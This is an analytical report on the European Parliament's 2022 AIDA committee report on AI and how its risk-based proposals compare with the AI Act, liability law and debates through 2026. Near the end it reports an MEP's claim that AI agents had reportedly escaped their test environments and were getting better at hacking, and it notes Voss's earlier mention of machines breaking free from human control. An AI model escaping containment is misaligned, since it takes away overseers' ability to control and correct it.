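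AI use still differs greatly between countries. In 2025, 42% of firms in Denmark used AI, compared with 5.2% in Romania and less than 9% in both Poland and Bulgaria. Voss's draft had described northern Europe as very advanced and southern and eastern Europe as lagging, and at least the gap between north and east remains.

Members had endorsed a Commission goal that 75% of European businesses should take up cloud computing, big data and AI by 2030. Because the goal covers all three technologies, AI use alone can't show whether the EU is on track to meet it. If the share of firms using AI kept growing by 6.5 percentage points a year, as it did between 2024 and 2025, it would reach just over half by 2030.

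Small and medium-sized firms still trail larger ones, as members had feared. Colajanni (2026) found this gap in every country she examined for *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a paper for the business association Eurochambres. She also found that higher AI adoption went with higher labour productivity, most clearly for image recognition and process automation. Members had hoped for this kind of gain, but AI may not have caused it, because more productive firms may simply adopt AI sooner.

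A Commission survey from October 2026 found a higher rate of adoption. According to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), 42% of small and medium-sized companies (including some larger "mid-caps") said they used AI or algorithmic management, which is software that helps managers organise work. That definition is broader than Eurostat's, and most users described their use as limited and experimental. High costs and a shortage of skills, which the 2022 report also mentioned, were holding back wider use.

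Members had welcomed the proposals for the Digital Markets Act, on dominant platforms, which passed in 2022, and the Chips Act, on semiconductor supply, which passed in 2023. The Commission has since gone well beyond the investment sums in the report. In February 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing sites for training advanced models.

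The €200 billion is eight times the annual equity investment in AI and blockchain that members had cited in 2022. But it is a target rather than a budget, because it includes private money the Commission hopes to attract.

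## Risk and regulation: which uses of AI should be controlled

Members wanted European companies and public services to adopt AI faster, but they also wanted limits on it. In the European Parliament's final report, they based most of those limits on how AI is used. They concluded from the six case studies that some uses are risky or harmful, and that the source of the danger is "not necessarily specific AI technologies themselves but their areas of application" (paragraph 96).

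Facial recognition shows why a law might regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The same software can unlock a phone for its owner or help the police pick a demonstrator out of a crowd. A law about the software would treat both uses alike, whereas a law about uses can permit the first and restrict the second. A law about uses should also last longer, because engineers change their methods more often than hospitals or police forces change their aims.

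### The tests for high risk

In paragraph 133 members divided uses into two groups. "High-risk" uses need strict additional safeguards in law, while "low-risk" ones may often need only transparency towards users and consumers. Paragraph 134 has the tests for telling them apart:

- the concrete use of the system and its context;
- the nature of the harm to fundamental rights, health or safety that people can expect from it;
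- how probable and how severe that harm is;
- whether the harm could be irreversible.

Members set no thresholds and did not rank the tests, so a system that very rarely kills someone and one that often causes small losses could each fall into either group.

Voss had taken a harder line in the European Parliament draft. He wrote that "it is not AI as a technology that should be regulated" and that intervention should depend "solely" on the type of risk. Members changed "not" to "not always" and asked for intervention "proportionate" to the risk. The plenary kept the new wording, since it appears in the European Parliament's summary of the resolution. Pingen (2022), in *MEPs Warn against Mass Surveillance through AI*, took it to mean that the EU should not always regulate AI as a technology. This implies it sometimes should, but members did not say when.

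The final report states a looser principle than the draft, but its tests are stricter. Members removed the system's complexity and autonomy and "the techniques used" from Voss's list of tests. These are all features of the technology, and Voss had included them even though he had just written that only risk should matter.

Most of the other changes on risk made the text more restrictive.

| Subject | Draft, November 2021 | Final report, March 2022 |
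|---|---|---|
| Low-risk uses | Businesses should regulate themselves | The law may often have to require transparency |
| Checks before sale | Developers' own assessments, with market surveillance, seem sufficient | Outside checks should complement developers' own assessments |
| Scoring of citizens | Against "unrestricted" large-scale scoring by public authorities | Against any scoring by authorities, companies or individuals |
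| Surveillance at work | A concern | "Should not be allowed" |
| Live facial recognition | Police should use it in select locations against serious crime | No position |
| Military AI | Exempt from civilian AI law | Separate from civilian uses, and under strict human control |

### Precaution and proof

Under the precautionary principle, lawmakers may act against a serious possible harm before scientists have proved it. Voss did not invoke the principle in his sections on risk, where he complained that many policymakers call for outright bans without analysing whether the bans are necessary.

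In paragraph 85 of the final report, members argued that even experts disagree about the future effects of AI, and that this uncertainty obliges legislators to take account of the precautionary principle. In paragraph 86 they wrote that an "exhaustive analysis of proportionality and necessity" must come before regulation, so that the rules do not hamper innovation. Paragraph 19 contains a compromise of sorts, in which precaution applies "when justified".

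These demands conflict most when a use is new. If nobody can predict how a system will affect elections or children, an exhaustive analysis of whether a rule is necessary will take years, and companies can sell the system in the meantime. If legislators act at once, they may block something harmless. A temporary rule with a fixed review date could reconcile the two demands, because the analysis would continue while the rule was in force. Members included both demands in their text and asked for "flexible and future-proof" rules on high-risk systems, but they did not propose a temporary rule.

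### Duties and liability

Members proposed more specific rules for systems already classified as high-risk. Developers would assess the risks before sale, and outside bodies would check their work. Systems that passed would carry the CE mark, which manufacturers already use to show that a product meets EU rules, and authorities would continue to monitor them on the market. Developers would also keep secure logs of what each system did, so that investigators could trace faults, and build in "stop buttons", which Voss had called "kill switches", so that a person could halt the system safely.

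Members also wanted people "always" to be able to understand a system's output and reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with their statements that explainability may not be possible in every instance (paragraph 139) and that keeping a human in the loop is not feasible in all cases (paragraph 57). They did not say whether a high-risk system that nobody can explain should be kept off the market.

They proposed two liability regimes. High-risk systems would be subject to compulsory insurance and strict liability, a duty to compensate for harm whether or not anyone was at fault. For all other systems, liability would still depend on fault, but courts would presume that the operator was at fault unless it proved that it had taken proper care.

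Suppose a high-risk system injures a patient. Under ordinary fault-based rules, the patient might have to show that the hospital was careless, which is difficult when even the hospital does not know how the software reached its decision. Under strict liability, the patient would only have to show that the system caused the injury. Compulsory insurance would make sure there was money to pay the claim.

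Voss had wanted victims to claim against the operator because the operator controls the risk and can often prevent harm at the lowest cost (the "cheapest cost avoider"). Members kept his two liability regimes but dropped this reasoning, and did not say who would be strictly liable.

Their case for changing liability law also fits poorly with the idea that risk comes from how AI is used. In paragraph 146 they attributed the need for change to the complexity and opacity of AI systems, their capacity to learn and the number of companies involved in making them. Most of these are properties of the technique, and they make a claim harder to prove whatever the system is used for.

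### Scoring, surveillance and weapons

Members opposed a few uses outright, although neither of their two groups covered uses too harmful for safeguards to be enough. They wrote that any form of "normative citizen scoring", in which an authority or company rates people on their general conduct, leads to a loss of autonomy and privacy, risks discrimination and conflicts with European values. They also asked the EU not to fund research on social scoring or mass surveillance.

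Members objected that AI surveillance at work often happens without workers' knowledge or consent, and that it harms their mental health. They condemned it in paragraph 80 and wrote that it should not be allowed. In paragraph 203, however, they asked that workers be protected from "undue" surveillance and that employers inform and consult them before using AI. Those duties would make little sense if all AI monitoring were illegal, so members probably meant to ban only its more intrusive forms.

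Members were clearest about weapons. International humanitarian law requires soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take precautions when attacking. Members wrote that machines cannot make these judgements as humans do. They acknowledged that AI might improve targeting and reduce casualties, but warned that this could make governments more willing to use force. They called for negotiations on a binding treaty to prohibit fully autonomous weapons, with a human always responsible for selecting a target and taking lethal action.

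### Three systems under the tests

In paragraph 17, members list automatic translation as low-risk AI. This is right for a tourist reading a menu, since a mistake would do little harm. But an asylum office might use the same software to translate an applicant's testimony, and a mistake could lead officials to send that person back to danger. That use should count as high-risk because the harm would be severe and perhaps irreversible. By listing translation as low-risk, members classified a technology rather than its uses, contrary to their own advice.

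Medical diagnosis is easier to classify. A missed tumour can be fatal, so the use is high-risk even if errors are rare. However, members noted that AI already outperforms doctors' diagnoses in several instances. Delaying such a system could also lead to deaths, but the tests cover only the harm a system may cause, not the harm it may prevent. Members deleted Voss's statement that the classification should recognise that AI can significantly reduce certain risks. They instead addressed diagnosis through duties, asking for something like a clinical trial and for health professionals to keep control of decisions.

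A general-purpose chatbot has no single answer because it has no single concrete use. One person asks it for a recipe and another for the dose of a medicine, while a manager asks it to rank job applicants. Regulators could classify it in at least three ways:

- By its most dangerous use. Strict duties would then apply even when people only want recipes.
- By the purpose that the developer states. A developer could then avoid the duties by ruling out risky uses in its terms of service.
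- By each customer's use. The manager's firm would then be responsible for a model that it did not build and cannot inspect.

### What members said about bias

Bias is also a problem of both use and technique. It does the most damage in particular uses, such as hiring or policing, but it often comes from the data developers train the system on.

In *Navigating the AI frontier*, Chiappetta (2023) analysed 42 statements by AIDA members, taken from the transcripts of two hearings in autumn 2021, one on data strategy and one on bias. She used critical discourse analysis, a method for examining how speakers frame an argument and what they take for granted in their wording. She sorted the statements into the themes of risk, bias and regulation.

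She found that members saw AI as both a risk and a source of innovation, but that distrust prevailed. They broadly agreed that AI can discriminate, especially against people on low incomes and racialised communities. Pernando Barrena Arza of The Left gave two examples from public services. Austria had used an algorithm to score unemployed people's job prospects and decide who got help first, and the Netherlands had used one to look for benefit fraud, mostly in poorer neighbourhoods. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked whether some decisions should be left entirely to humans, who can explain and justify them.

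Kosma Złotowski of the ECR disagreed with most of the others. He asked whether a decision could be discriminatory if the system had used objective, well-structured data, and suggested that overriding such a decision might mean "manipulating the technology" for political reasons.

Chiappetta argues that members' understanding of AI was limited, and that some of them thought of it as sentient. Her evidence for the second claim is thin. Her main example is Gilles Lebreton of ID, who asked whether AI could now create its own selection criteria and so produce its own bias. That is a fair description of machine learning, in which a system finds patterns that nobody programmed, and it does not imply that the system is conscious. She is more convincing in pointing out that members had not defined "fairness" or decided whether designers, operators or regulators should be accountable. She also acknowledges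 that members' questions may reflect their party's position more than their own beliefs.

The bias hearing took place on 30 November 2021, after Voss had finished his draft but about two weeks before the deadline for amendments. At the hearing, Pilar del Castillo Vera of the EPP said that even a rigorously tested system may produce biased results in the real world. The same point appears in paragraph 138 of the final report but not in the corresponding paragraph of the draft. The hearing may have prompted the addition, although someone could have made the point independently.

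### "Narrow" AI and superintelligence

In paragraph 15, members wrote that AI could still handle only well-defined tasks within a single field, such as chess or image recognition. They called this "narrow" or "weak" AI and described it as no more than a tool that provides recommendations and predictions.

This is no longer true. It was already doubtful in 2022, because language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could translate, summarise and answer questions without separate training for each task. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, six months after the plenary vote. A single model can now write software, analyse images and discuss a medical history. Developers also use such models as agents, which carry out long series of actions on a computer rather than only recommending them.

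The use-based account depends on the mistaken assumption that every AI system does one job. If that were true, regulators could always look up the job and assess its risk.

In paragraph 16 members discussed general AI and superintelligence, meaning machines that outperform humans in many or nearly all areas. They called these hypothetical and wrote that there were doubts about whether "our technologies and scientific laws" allowed them. Voss had written of "significant" doubts and mentioned the fear that machines might break free from human control, but members removed the adjective and the mention of this fear. They added that legislators should deal with harm that AI was demonstrably already causing, such as racial and sex discrimination.

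That last point was sound, but it did not justify setting the other risk aside, since legislators can work on both. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the idea is still partly speculative. But members named no scientific law that would rule it out, and general-purpose models have since weakened doubts about whether it is technically possible.

### The AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. It follows the use-based approach for most systems, with four classes where AIDA's members had two.

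| Class | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; reading workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | Nobody may sell or use the system for this purpose |
| High-risk | Hiring, credit scoring, access to public benefits | Risk management, logs, human oversight and an assessment before sale |
| Transparency risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must be told that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content |
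| Minimal risk | Spam filters, most video games | No new duties |

The Act is less strict about surveillance at work than AIDA's members were, since it generally treats software that monitors workers' performance as high-risk rather than banning it. It does not cover purely military systems.

Much of the Act resembles the members' proposals, but this does not show that they influenced it. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already included logs, a stop button and a ban on social scoring by public authorities, before Voss wrote his draft. AIDA's members had also opposed social scoring by private companies, which the adopted Act bans, but many other people took part in the negotiations that led to that change.

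The biggest addition was a set of rules for general-purpose models, which neither the Commission's proposal nor AIDA's final report had contained. Developers of these models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk", must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

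That threshold measures the technology regardless of how it is used. The EU thus ended up regulating both AI models and their uses, an outcome that "not always" described more accurately than Voss's original "not".

The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems, which are closest to what AIDA's members proposed, do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

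### Liability and Voss's later views

The members' liability plan has had less success. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove their case, but did not include strict liability. Stieffatre's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* reported on an EPRS study of September 2024 that recommended covering general-purpose AI and turning the directive into a wider law on software. The study also recommended that the Commission take account of the Parliament's 2020 request for strict liability for operators of high-risk systems.

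The Commission instead announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. In a plenary debate on 22 October 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed reluctance in the Council (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already cover some of the problem. The revised directive treats software as a product, a change AIDA's members had wanted the Commission to consider. But Brando Benifei, who negotiated the AI Act for the Parliament, told Soares that fines under the Act punish companies without compensating victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation.

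Voss now wants much stronger controls than he did in 2021. In September 2026 he said that the Commission was responding too slowly to advances in AI and the security risks they bring, according to Haberler's *AP'li Voss, AB Komisyonunun yapay zeka güvenlik risklerine yanıt veremediğini söyledi* (2026). He also called the implementation of the AI Act inadequate. In the October debate he proposed international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with mandatory testing before sale, incident reports and liability rules.

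In his draft, Voss had found self-assessment by developers "sufficiently robust" and written that nobody needed to rewrite the law to stop intelligent machines from taking over. He always held that regulation should follow risk, so his principles may not have changed, but his estimate of the risk has clearly risen.

Other members still disagree about how much to regulate. In the same debate, Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, said that the Greens and Socialists were living on a "different planet" if they wanted more rules while European developers fell behind. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, replied that AI agents had reportedly escaped from their test environments and that models were getting better at hacking.

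On 12 November 2026 the Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in democracy and public administration by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. Haberler's *Avrupa Parlamentosu yapay zekada insan denetimi çağrısını 405 oyla kabul etti* (2026) describes it as non-binding, like the resolution of 2022. Members wanted humans to oversee any AI that EU institutions use, and opposed purely automated political decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). They also called for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security, whereas in 2022 the Parliament had asked for a binding treaty only on autonomous weapons.
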